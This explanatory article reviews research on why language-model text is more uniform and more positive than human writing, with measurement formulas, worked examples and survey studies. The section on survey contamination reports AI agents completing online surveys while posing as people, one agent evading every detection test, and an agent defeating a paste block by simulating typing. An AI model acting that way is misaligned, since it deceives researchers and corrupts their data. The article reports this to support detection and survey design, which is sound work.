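# Why text written by language models is more uniform and more positive than human writing, especially about social groups

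## What it means for text to be uniform or positive, and how both are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of human writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers who compare sets of model and human answers on the same subject repeatedly find that the model answers tend to vary less and to be more favourable and agreeable. The loss of variety is usually called homogenisation. Positivity is a shift in a set of texts towards favourable or approved content, relative to what people wrote on the same question. Both terms describe one set of texts relative to another, so the results depend heavily on which sets researchers compare and what they measure.

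Suppose a survey asks people how they feel about immigrants in their town. One respondent writes that her dentist is an immigrant and she has never given it much thought. Another complains that rents went up and nobody asked the people already living there. A man likes his neighbours but crosses the road to avoid the crowd outside the station. A woman who came from abroad herself finds the question odd. An assistant asked the same question four times might answer that immigrants bring valuable skills that enrich the community; that newcomers contribute a great deal, although integration takes time; that people who start again in a new country show real resilience; and that diversity makes a town stronger, even if it brings challenges. In these invented examples, the human answers vary in subject and mood, while the assistant's all praise immigrants or the diversity they bring, which makes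 them both more uniform and more positive.

Researchers make at least four such comparisons. The first compares people's answers with a model's, as in the survey, to test whether the model's answers could replace people's. The second examines writing assistance. People write or finish all the texts, but only some of them see a model's suggestions. The best-known experiment of this kind is Doshi and Hauser's 2024 study of short stories. The third compares a model's portrayals of different groups. If its stories about one group resemble one another more than its stories about another group do, the model shows homogeneity bias. The fourth compares models with one another to test whether a reader who switches from one company's assistant to another's would find anything new. Results from one comparison do not carry over to the others. For example, a model that describes everyone in the same bland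 terms is more uniform than people are but shows no homogeneity bias.

### Where several answers to one question come from

Developers build an assistant from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the opening of an angry letter, it will probably continue in the same angry tone. Post-training teaches the model to answer questions. Developers first train it on example answers written by people or other models. They then apply preference tuning, in which people or automatic graders choose between candidate answers and training makes the favoured kind more likely.

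The finished model still does not contain one fixed answer to each prompt. At every step it gives a score z to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, which may be part of a word). The program converts the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random. The conversion depends on a setting called temperature, T:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

If the text so far is "Immigrants bring" and three possible continuations, "skills", "trouble" and "recipes", have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The probability of "skills" rises to 87 per cent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51 per cent at temperature 2. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely words. With top-p at 0.9, the program keeps the fewest words whose probabilities add up to more than 90 per cent, so at temperature 1 "recipes" never appears. Uniform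 answers can therefore come from the probabilities that training produced or from the settings used to sample from them.

### A definition of narrowing

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a study of book reviews and computer code, put the idea into a form that a researcher can test. Take texts x from a human source and from a model, and let h be a function that reads one attribute off a text, such as its sentiment or its topic. The model's output has narrowed if

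Dispersion of h(x) over the model's texts < Dispersion of h(x) over the source texts

Homogenisation means that a stated attribute has smaller dispersion in the model's texts than in the human texts they are compared with. Dispersion is any measure of how spread out the attribute's values are. Wu and colleagues use human writing that probably went into the model's training as the comparison. For a survey, the natural comparison is people's answers to the same question.

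Researchers have to say which attribute they are measuring, because a set of texts can become more uniform in one attribute and more varied in another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the Olmo 3 models through their training and found that wording can stay varied while meaning converges. The amount of variation also depends on the range of prompts. Wu and colleagues distinguish variation among answers to a single prompt from variation across a whole domain. If a model always praised immigrants for their resilience and pensioners for their wisdom, there would be some variation across the domain but almost none among its answers to either prompt.

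*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) defines homogenisation as the loss of diversity in a model's output distribution, without the human comparison that some other definitions include. It adds that where people hold diverse values, a homogeneous model's answers must fall towards one part of the human range. If that part is the favourable end, the texts are positive as well as uniform.

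### Measuring spread

The most common measure relies on embeddings. An encoder, itself a kind of language model, turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings should end up as vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. For n texts with vectors z, the mean pairwise similarity is the average over all pairs:

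S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(z(i), z(j)), for all i < j

Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. Three human answers have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine of a pair is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The three pairs have cosines of 0.8, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.47. Three model answers have the vectors (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6). Their cosines are 0.96, 0.8 and 0.936, which average 0.90. The higher average means the model's answers are more uniform than the human answers on this attribute.

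If a researcher sorts answers into categories first, simpler arithmetic will do. Entropy is

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

where p(k) is the share of answers in category k. It is zero when all answers fall into one category and greatest when they spread evenly. The variation ratio is the share of answers that differ from the most common one, 1 − p(max). Suppose that ten people give four favourable, three mixed and three hostile answers, and that ten draws from a model give eight favourable and two mixed. Entropy is 1.57 bits for the people and 0.72 for the model; the variation ratio is 0.6 for the people and 0.2 for the model. Both figures would be the same if the model's eight answers had been hostile, so neither can detect positivity.

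Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a different idea from ecology, where diversity can mean the effective number of species in a population. Their score starts from the full table of similarities between n texts. Divide every entry by n and find the table's eigenvalues λ, which describe how much of the set lies along each independent direction. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

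The result is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if no two have anything in common. The three human vectors above have eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give a score of 1.89. This is close to the maximum of 2 for vectors in two dimensions. The model's vectors have eigenvalues of 0.93, 0.07 and 0, which give a score of 1.28, so its three texts amount to little more than one distinct answer.

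Friedman and Dieng object to measuring diversity by average similarity because it becomes less sensitive as a set becomes more diverse. Suppose a large set of texts is split into equal groups, with identical texts inside each group and nothing shared between groups. The average dissimilarity is about 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight. Each doubling of the number of groups raises this average by less, while the Vendi score doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8.

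A recent benchmark, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026), supports the complaint. It tested 21 measures against three components of diversity. Variety is the number of categories present, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how far apart the categories are. In a survey, these would be how many opinions people hold, how evenly people divide among them, and how much the opinions differ. The test was whether each measure correctly ranked series of datasets in which only one component changed. Mean pairwise distance, which is one minus the average cosine, did fairly well on simulated vectors, but its accuracy roughly halved on real sentences from Wikipedia. Graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 on real text, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi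 score. No measure responded to only one component. The ranking may not transfer to survey answers, because the benchmark used sentences on different topics, while answers to a survey question share a topic and differ in stance.

All these tools measure stance poorly. "They have been good for the town" and "they have been bad for the town" differ by one word, so an encoder may well place them close together. One remedy is a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Karouzos and colleagues use one alongside embeddings, but they warn that spread in text is not the same as a range of viewpoints, because a model could keep the statistical spread high and still lose whole perspectives.

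*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores with human judgments. People saw pairs of GPT-4o answers and said whether the two were meaningfully different. Across 105 pairs, embedding distance had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the majority verdict, and a measure of vocabulary had 0.63. Language models that were told what counts as a difference for each task reached 0.90 or more. Embedding distance matched human judgments fairly well on questions of opinion (0.79) but poorly on questions with a single right answer (0.43), where two differently worded replies can give the same answer. The study was small, with only 22 annotators and 15 pairs for each type of task.

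### Measuring tone

There are two main ways to calculate a sentiment score, a number for how positive or negative a text is. One uses a list that gives a value to each of several thousand words, and a program adds up or averages the values of the listed words in the text. If "valuable" and "enrich" count +2 each and "challenges" counts −1, a language model's answer that contains all three and no other listed words has a total of +3. The other uses a classifier, which learns from texts that people have labelled as positive or negative and then rates a new text as a whole with a probability or a grade. Unlike a simple word list, a classifier can take account of negation and word order.

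To measure positivity, a researcher subtracts the average positivity score of human texts from that of the model's texts on the same question. The comparison is needed because the model's texts could score high on a subject that people write about just as warmly.

Both kinds of tool make mistakes that matter for questions about groups. A word list may score the complaint about rents in the opening example as neutral because it contains no obviously negative word. Any program that misses the irony in "Lovely, another welcome committee" will score it as positive. "Wicked" and "sick" are praise in some dialects, but a classifier trained on newspaper prose can mistake them for abuse. Model answers contain little irony or slang, so these errors mainly affect the scores for human text, and they can make the gap between human and model text look larger or smaller than it is.

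Tone and spread are separate properties, but on a bounded scale each limits the other. If scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, their standard deviation can be as large as 0.5, but if they average 0.9, it cannot exceed 0.3. A strongly positive set of texts must therefore be fairly uniform in sentiment, though its meaning and wording can still vary. When a study finds that sentiment is both more positive and less varied, the lower variation may only reflect the higher average.

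### What can mislead

Measured similarity between texts can depend on their length, and this has already invalidated one published result. Liu had reported that on two political Reddit forums, conservative users' comments became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while liberal users' comments changed far less. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined this finding by cutting each of 20,000 comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, the encoder in the original study, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the reported effect, although the comments and their authors were the same throughout.

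Conservative users' comments on the forum shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Similarity fell and levelled off with length, and the levelling looked like a rise when compared with the earlier downward trend. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any author, camp and month, and the resulting data still showed 81 per cent of the difference between the two camps. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference disappeared under all three encoders they tried. The same artefact appeared on two technical Stack Exchange sites because answers there had grown longer.

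The average pairwise cosine can easily mislead, and its formula shows why. For n vectors of length 1, it equals (s·s − n) / (n(n − 1)), where s is the sum of the vectors. In the worked example, the human vectors add up to (1.8, 1.6), so s·s is 5.8 and the score is (5.8 − 3) / 6, which is again 0.47. Anything the texts have in common makes s longer and raises the score, and shared text length or format can do this as easily as shared meaning.

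Similarity scores depend heavily on the encoder. Random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.924 with DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences, and 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet, which were. The 0.90 in the worked example would therefore be below the average for random pairs with DeBERTa and far above it with mpnet. The encoder also affects the measured differences between groups of texts. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), one estimated effect for GPT-4o was −0.022 with the main encoder, −0.014 with a second and −0.039 with a third, so the sign stayed the same but the size varied nearly threefold. A similarity score should be reported with a baseline from random pairs, and preferably with results from a second encoder.

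Liu and Shu also rated 31 published and preprinted studies for their exposure to the length artefact. Of the five that rely on encoders like DeBERTa, four were rated medium risk or higher, including one on how alike a model's texts about different social groups are. A rating of medium or higher means that the conditions for an error are present, but the result may still be right. A sound experimental design protects against a poor encoder. Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned which writers received an AI's idea, and those writers' stories were still more similar under all three encoders. The standard correction, which subtracts the average vector and rescales the remainders to length 1, can distort results. It reversed the sign of this effect because the aided stories lay close to the average and rescaling magnified their small differences.

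Temperature is easier to handle, provided that researchers report it. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6, while Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, so the raw figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. However, temperature is unlikely to explain all of the uniformity. Davey and colleagues cite earlier work that used a sampling method designed for variety, at temperature 2.0, and still found that 81 per cent of pairs of answers from the same model had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

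Researchers can't sample one person fifty times as they can a model, so Davey and colleagues compared repeated answers from each model with answers from different people. They gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open models and collected answers from about three people per prompt. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. Some of that gap reflects differences among people rather than repetitiveness in any one model. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison on the ground that people hear from many other people but tend to consult one model. When they compared answers from different models instead, similarity fell to 0.750 and the gap with people shrank from 0.200 to 0.093, so more than half of the original gap came from using the same model repeatedly. The models' answers were still more alike than people's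 in every language except Basque, where people's answers were more alike.

Unequal numbers of texts can distort a comparison too. An average over pairs has the same expected value for three texts as for fifty, but the Vendi score cannot exceed the number of texts, so three human texts can score at most 3 while fifty model texts can score up to 50. Differences in length could also distort the comparison, since the models wrote about four times as much as the people. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and measured again, once with a different encoder and once with no encoder, by dividing the number of four-character strings that two answers share by the number that appear in either. The gap hardly changed in either case. They admit that the cut is crude, because it mostly compares complete human answers with the openings of model answers.

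More dispersion does not always mean better writing, since random characters are also very diverse. Of the 253 pairs of models in the study, only eight were less alike than the people, and each of the eight included one of the two smallest models, which often produced gibberish in languages other than English.

### When the human texts are the more alike

In one study of ordinary, competent text, the model's writing was, contrary to expectation, slightly less uniform than the human writing. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, January 2026) took 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write two new versions of each abstract, one by summarising the paper and one by rewriting the original abstract. The average similarity was 0.101 among the human abstracts, 0.098 among the summaries and 0.081 among the rewrites.

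This result concerns vocabulary, because similarity was measured by word overlap, with rare words counting for more, rather than by embeddings. The differences are small, and length may account for part of them, since the human abstracts were also the longest and longer texts have more chances to share words. Each abstract also described a different paper, so the model had 150 different things to write about instead of one common question to answer. The same texts do show the usual pattern in length, which varied much less among the rewritten abstracts than among the human ones, with a standard deviation of 21 tokens against 52.

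Akpinar and colleagues suspect that the conventions of the field explain this result. Machine learning researchers learn to write abstracts by reading other abstracts, so they repeat the same structure and stock phrases, and a model that paraphrases them breaks up the formula. The variety of human writing therefore also depends on how people were trained to write. In a genre with strict conventions, human texts are already so similar that a model's texts can't be much more uniform, and the human texts may even be the more uniform of the two. Open survey questions impose few conventions, and people's answers to them vary widely. We can therefore infer little from a finding in one genre about the size of the gap in another, and nothing about whether human writing is more varied in general.

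### Where uniformity is wanted

Whether a narrow set of answers is a fault depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found that a model's solutions to programming problems used fewer algorithms than human solutions did, but were more often correct and efficient. Few programmers would object to having less incorrect or inefficient code, but Wu and colleagues note that many companies with near-identical code could share the same security holes. Jain and colleagues list eight kinds of task and describe the sort of difference between answers that a user would find meaningful in each.

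| Kind of task | Example | Differences worth having |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Other correct answers |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Other outcomes |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Other methods, same result |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Other solutions |
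| Encyclopaedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Other factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other plots, tones or forms |
| Advice or opinion | A present for Mother's Day | Other views |

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes the purposes that call for consistent text from those that call for variety. Factual accuracy and safety call for consistency, whereas usefulness in open-ended work and the fair portrayal of groups call for variety. Questions about a social group usually involve more than one of these purposes. For example, a model should always give the same figure for the share of a town's residents who were born abroad, but if it always gives the same answer about what the town's residents think of their neighbours, it misreports their opinions. In portrayals of groups, uniformity can mean erasure, when texts omit a group altogether,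 or stereotype, when they show it in only one role.

The demands also conflict, and Dhingra argues that training a model to meet one can make it worse at meeting another. For example, a developer has good reason to want a model that never expresses contempt for immigrants unprompted. If the model learns this too broadly, it will also leave out the contempt when a researcher asks it to answer as a town's residents would, including those angry about rents.

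## What people and models write in answer to the same survey questions

A colleague told Janet Xu, who studies organisations at Stanford's business school, that some answers to open survey questions no longer looked human. They were longer, had fewer typos and were suspiciously nice. People's answers usually contain "some amount of snark", Xu told Zulkey (2024) in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) then asked survey participants whether they used language models, and separately compared people's answers with models' answers.

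To get human answers that no chatbot could have influenced, Zhang, Xu and Alvero used data that three studies had collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The models' answers were more alike and more positive than the human ones, particularly when sensitive questions asked for descriptions of social groups. People wrote in more concrete and emotional terms and used more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The models described such groups in neutral, abstract terms.

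In this comparison, the researchers generated the model answers themselves. Real participants may instead ask a model to help phrase an opinion they already hold, or they may paste in the question and submit the model's answer. Xu worries more about participants who borrow a model's account of what people think, because their answers then reflect a common tendency instead of a personal view. The comparison most resembles this wholesale borrowing, so it probably overstates how much models change the answers in a survey whose participants mostly want help with wording.

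### More praise or less hostility

A set of answers can become more positive on average without containing more praise. Suppose 100 people describe a group, and each answer scores −1 if hostile, 0 if neutral and +1 if warm. If 30 answers are hostile, 50 neutral and 20 warm, the average is −0.10. If a model gives no hostile answers, 80 neutral ones and 20 warm ones, the average is +0.20, the same as if it gives 30 hostile, 20 neutral and 50 warm answers.

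Zhang, Xu and Alvero's findings look more like a loss of hostility than a gain in praise. Neutral wording and less dehumanising language would both raise a sentiment score even if the models praised nobody. On questions about groups, "more positive" therefore probably means largely "less hostile", though the models may also have added some praise.

Models can add praise. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared people's answers with those of models instructed to answer as particular people. On labMT, a list that rates the happiness of words from 1 to 9, the models' answers averaged 5.99 and the human answers 5.60. The study then calculated how much each word contributed to this difference, based on how far the word's rating lies from the human average and how much its frequency differed between the two sets of answers. The models'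 average was higher both because they used positive words more often and because they used negative words less often.

The difference matters most to people who study prejudice. Extra praise would inflate the average, but researchers could still find the hostile answers in the data. They can't measure prejudice if those answers are missing. Xu gives the example of a workplace survey on diversity, where an employer who reads only kind remarks about every group could conclude that the firm has no problem with discrimination.

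### NORC's comparison, and what fine-tuning changed

NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, has twice compared models with members of its AmeriSpeak panel, on questions that did not ask about social groups. For *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents* (Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked people and models which problems the government should work on in the next year. When given a target length, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 tended to exceed it. The human answers had a lower average readability score than the models' answers, but the human scores varied much more.

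The later test, Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025), *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, used about 1,000 panel answers to a question about what AI means to the respondent. It compared them with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. None of the five models matched the length of people's answers. Readability was fairly similar, but lexical diversity was very different. The measure of lexical diversity was the corrected type-token ratio:

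CTTR = number of different words / √(2 × total number of words)

This ratio measures the vocabulary within a single answer. A 12-word answer that repeats nothing scores 2.4, while a 72-word answer with 50 different words scores 4.2. A model could give nearly the same 72-word answer a thousand times and get a high score each time. NORC's results therefore show that the models did not write like the panel. Apart from the narrower spread of readability in 2024, they give little evidence about whether the models' answers resembled one another.

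Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained it further) on 100 human answers. Its answers became more like the panel's in length and variety of vocabulary, and they expressed a range of attitudes. The off-the-shelf model had written a paragraph that defined AI and ended with its potential to revolutionise industries. The fine-tuned model's answers included "hype", "AI is the future!" and "Soulless software created by the devil himself", and one contained the garbled word "preformoundary". Because 100 examples were enough to produce short, rude and careless answers, the model's usual blandness was not due to an inability to write differently.

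Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner show a selection of answers, and their three measures cover only the form of the text, so the fine-tuned model may still get the proportions of hostile and enthusiastic answers wrong. Fine-tuning also requires human answers to imitate.

The models in NORC's tests are now old, but newer ones still differ from people in similar ways. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) used three surveys from before 2020, which covered PhD students, scientists' use of social media, and mental health in technology jobs. Answers that gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash generated from the question alone were about twice as long as people's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also imitated individual respondents from a written portrait of each. A single imitated answer often looked human, but the imitated respondents were too diligent across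 the whole survey. In the PhD survey, the standard deviation of a respondent's answer lengths, divided by their average, was 0.67 for people and 0.33 for the imitations. A respondent's shortest answer typically had two words for people and six for the imitations. In the mental health survey, the imitations typically filled in ten open fields, while people filled in two.

### How many participants use a model

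Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed about 800 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They promised participants that admitting to using a language model would not affect their eligibility for later studies. Thirty-four per cent said they had used one to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey, about a quarter of the participants did so sometimes and fewer than a tenth very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Those who never used a model often gave moral reasons, such as that it would be cheating or would harm the research. Participants who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using one.

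The 34 per cent is a share of people, not of answers. If each of those people used a model for one answer in ten, and everyone wrote the same number of answers, models would have helped with 3.4 per cent of answers. Later measurements cover different things, and their results vary widely.

In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether each answer in seven surveys came from an AI. It flagged an average of 31 per cent in three surveys from 2023 and 2024, and 6 per cent in four from 2021, when any hit was almost certainly a mistake. GPT-4 was much less reliable and flagged 42 per cent of the 2021 answers. In a stricter method, they had a language model answer the questions in advance, then searched the surveys for close matches. At its higher thresholds, this method flagged only 2 to 5 per cent of the later answers, but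 it could easily miss an AI answer if the participant had worded the prompt differently. The true share of AI answers in the later surveys could be a few per cent or around a quarter.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, watched what people did during a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. (This is Zane Xu, not Janet Xu.) They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older site for paid online tasks.

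AI agents, programs that can fill in a whole survey through a web browser, pose a separate problem. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on known agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did, then used them on seven online platforms.

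| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | People who say they have used a model for open answers | 34% |
| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | Answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo takes for AI text | 31% after ChatGPT, 6% before |
| Xu and Malkin | People flagged in one survey for pasting or admitting AI use | 8% on Prolific, 84% on MTurk |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | People who fail at least one of five tests for agents | 6% on Prolific, 41% on MTurk, 2.4% in person |

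Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. Only one agent evaded all the tests. Its designer knew every test in advance, and it cost $6.23 to run per survey, while each survey paid $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use a model to improve their own answers, as many of the participants in the 34 per cent described doing. Software that analyses the text is unlikely to catch those people either. Wang and colleagues tried six existing detectors on the three surveys, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best scores for fully generated answers ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 across the surveys. For human answers that a model had polished, no detector averaged above 0.74 on any survey.

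Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that warnings about AI in surveys conflate three problems: a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey from a link, and an agent that keeps up a false identity on a platform for months. Each calls for different evidence and defences. They also argue that published rates of assistance are inflated because researchers reported them before routine quality checks. One of the five signatories works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal *PNAS* rejected the letter. Their distinction between the three problems is still a good one. The 2026 results suggest that agents are uncommon on some platforms, but it is much less certain how many people get ordinary help with wording.

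In Xu and Malkin's data, the answers that flagged participants submitted to a question about drone data had an average embedding similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for everyone else. The flagged answers mentioned more themes, with a median of four per answer against one, but their wording was more alike. When asked whom they would invite to dinner, 16 of 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, and six of those named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist. The others most often chose a friend, a relative or someone else they knew personally.

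These figures agree with the earlier comparison but are weak evidence on their own. By the study's percentages, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from MTurk and 145 of the other 153 from Prolific, so comparing the two groups is nearly the same as comparing the two websites. About 41 per cent of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The flagged answers were also longer (a median of 31 words against 12), and longer texts can score as more similar even when people wrote all of them.

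### How pasted answers can hide a difference between groups

Model answers can shift a survey's results. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among in-person participants. After they removed everyone who failed a test designed to detect AI agents, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

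Zhang, Xu and Alvero worry about masking, in which real differences in attitude disappear from the data because model text replaced what people would have said. An invented example shows how this works. Two groups answer an open question about immigration, and a researcher scores each answer from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable). The first group's true average is m = +0.5 and the second's is −0.5. Model answers average M = +0.8 whichever group submits them. If a share q of a group pastes model answers, and those who do so hold typical views for their group, the researcher sees

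Observed average = (1 − q) × m + q × M

| Share pasting in first group | Share pasting in second group | First group's average | Second group's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | +0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 25% | +0.575 | −0.175 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 40% | +0.53 | +0.02 | 0.51 |
| 40% | 10% | +0.62 | −0.37 | 0.99 |

When both groups paste model answers equally often, the gap shrinks by exactly that share. The tone of the answers doesn't affect the gap in this case, because it shifts both averages equally, but it does when the shares differ. If 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second paste, the gap falls by almost half, and the second group appears slightly favourable although it was hostile on average. If the shares are reversed, the gap barely moves, though both averages are too high. If 40 per cent of the first group and nobody in the second paste, the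 gap widens to 1.12.

Unequal use is realistic, since Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that reported use varied with party, race, sex and education. A survey comparing Republicans with Democrats could therefore find a difference that is too small or too large, depending on which side is more hostile to the group. Their figure of 34 per cent is not an estimate of q, because q is the share of people who paste an answer to this particular question. The distortion would be smaller if participants told the model what they thought and it kept their view, and larger if the most hostile people were the most likely to paste.

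Researchers can't rely on a narrow spread of answers to reveal that people pasted in model text. Suppose that attitudes in the second group have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that every model answer scores exactly +0.8. If a quarter of the group pastes in model answers, the standard deviation rises to 0.71 and the group looks more divided, because the identical answers are far from the group's own average.

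### What survey designers can do

Xu advises writing short, clear questions, because many participants who reported using AI said they did so when the instructions confused them. That is a sensible reason to improve a questionnaire, but it relies on participants' own explanations, and none of these studies compared clearer wording with less clear wording. There is little evidence so far that shortening a survey reduces AI use. Xu and Malkin flagged 8 per cent of participants in a five-minute survey on Prolific and 2 per cent in a ten-minute version, but with only 50 people in each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

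In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking people not to use AI and blocking pasting reduce model use. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of a task that involved summarising a medical abstract, and estimated model use with a classifier they had trained on human and model summaries. The estimate was 27.6 per cent with no precautions, 24.0 per cent with a direct request alone, 24.1 per cent with blocked pasting alone and 15.8 per cent with both. An indirect request to use their own words had no clear effect. Summarising an abstract is tedious work that models do well, so the figures may not carry over to questions about opinions.

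The direct request had a drawback, because among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those from workers who had received it kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Requests may also make people less willing to admit using a model. Of 31 workers whose speed or pasted text revealed that they had used one, only 11 admitted it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, raises the concern that a warning may give participants the idea. Xu and Malkin did not find this. They flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid AI and four of the 50 they did not ask, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

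Asking for answers without AI seems to deter some agents. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude agent completed 17 of 30 runs of the ordinary survey and none of 30 when the survey included that request. Perplexity's agent dropped from 21 completed runs to 7, and Google's Gemini agent completed neither version. These agents ran with simple prompts, and a determined user could write better ones.

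Some participants still use a model when a survey blocks pasting, and the block can lead others to give useless answers. After disabling pasting on MTurk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants still used a model, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions or wrote about something unrelated. Blocking pasting also removes one of the best clues to who used a model, and the Claude agent got around the block by simulating typing. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result on Prolific. In the pilot, 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text, while in the main study, which blocked both actions, 4.7 per cent tried to. But the main study also added several other checks, and copying or pasting does not prove that anyone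 used a model.

Requiring spoken answers would prevent pasting, but participants could still read a chatbot's answer aloud. The available experiments test how speech affects answers, but not whether it reduces the use of models. Revilla and Couper (2026), in *Expanding Survey Response Options*, found that groups encouraged to use voice input gave a higher proportion of valid answers than the control group and generally mentioned more themes. *New avenues in survey data collection* randomly assigned 2,402 smartphone users to speak or type their answers to questions about political attitudes. The spoken and typed answers differed in length, vocabulary, topics and sentiment. If a long-running survey switches from typing to speech, researchers therefore can't directly compare the tone of the new and old answers.

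## Why training narrows what a model writes

NORC's fine-tuning experiment showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo could write short, rude replies that its earlier training had made unlikely. Besides text prediction, example answers and preference tuning, developers now often train models with rewards on tasks that a program can check. The chat format and sampling settings also affect what the finished assistant writes. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, a study of the climate solutions that models propose, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) call post-training the most consistently identified cause of uniform output. Researchers disagree about which part of post-training narrows output most, and the answer seems to differ from model to model.

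### Text prediction

Training a model only to predict the next word does not favour narrower writing. For each word of the training text, the model receives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to that word. Suppose that 60 per cent of letters with a certain opening continue warmly and 40 per cent critically. The average penalty is 0.67 for a model that predicts this split, but 0.98 for one that gives the warm continuation 90 per cent, because its penalty for each critical letter is much larger. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true split.

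This split is the one in the training text, which developers have filtered and which contains far more writing from some people than from others. Peter and colleagues use base models as their standard of comparison and argue that this choice is conservative. A base model already compresses the filtered text, so any narrowing measured against it probably understates the distance from the full range of human opinion.

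### Example answers from a few sources

Fine-tuning, the next stage, applies the same penalty to a much smaller set of texts, and the model learns however much variety those texts have. Skobelev, Fithian and Han found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that fine-tuning can leave a model too varied as well as too uniform. But the example answers used to train assistants now often come from a handful of other models, and a model trained to match the answers of one or two others closely will write like them.

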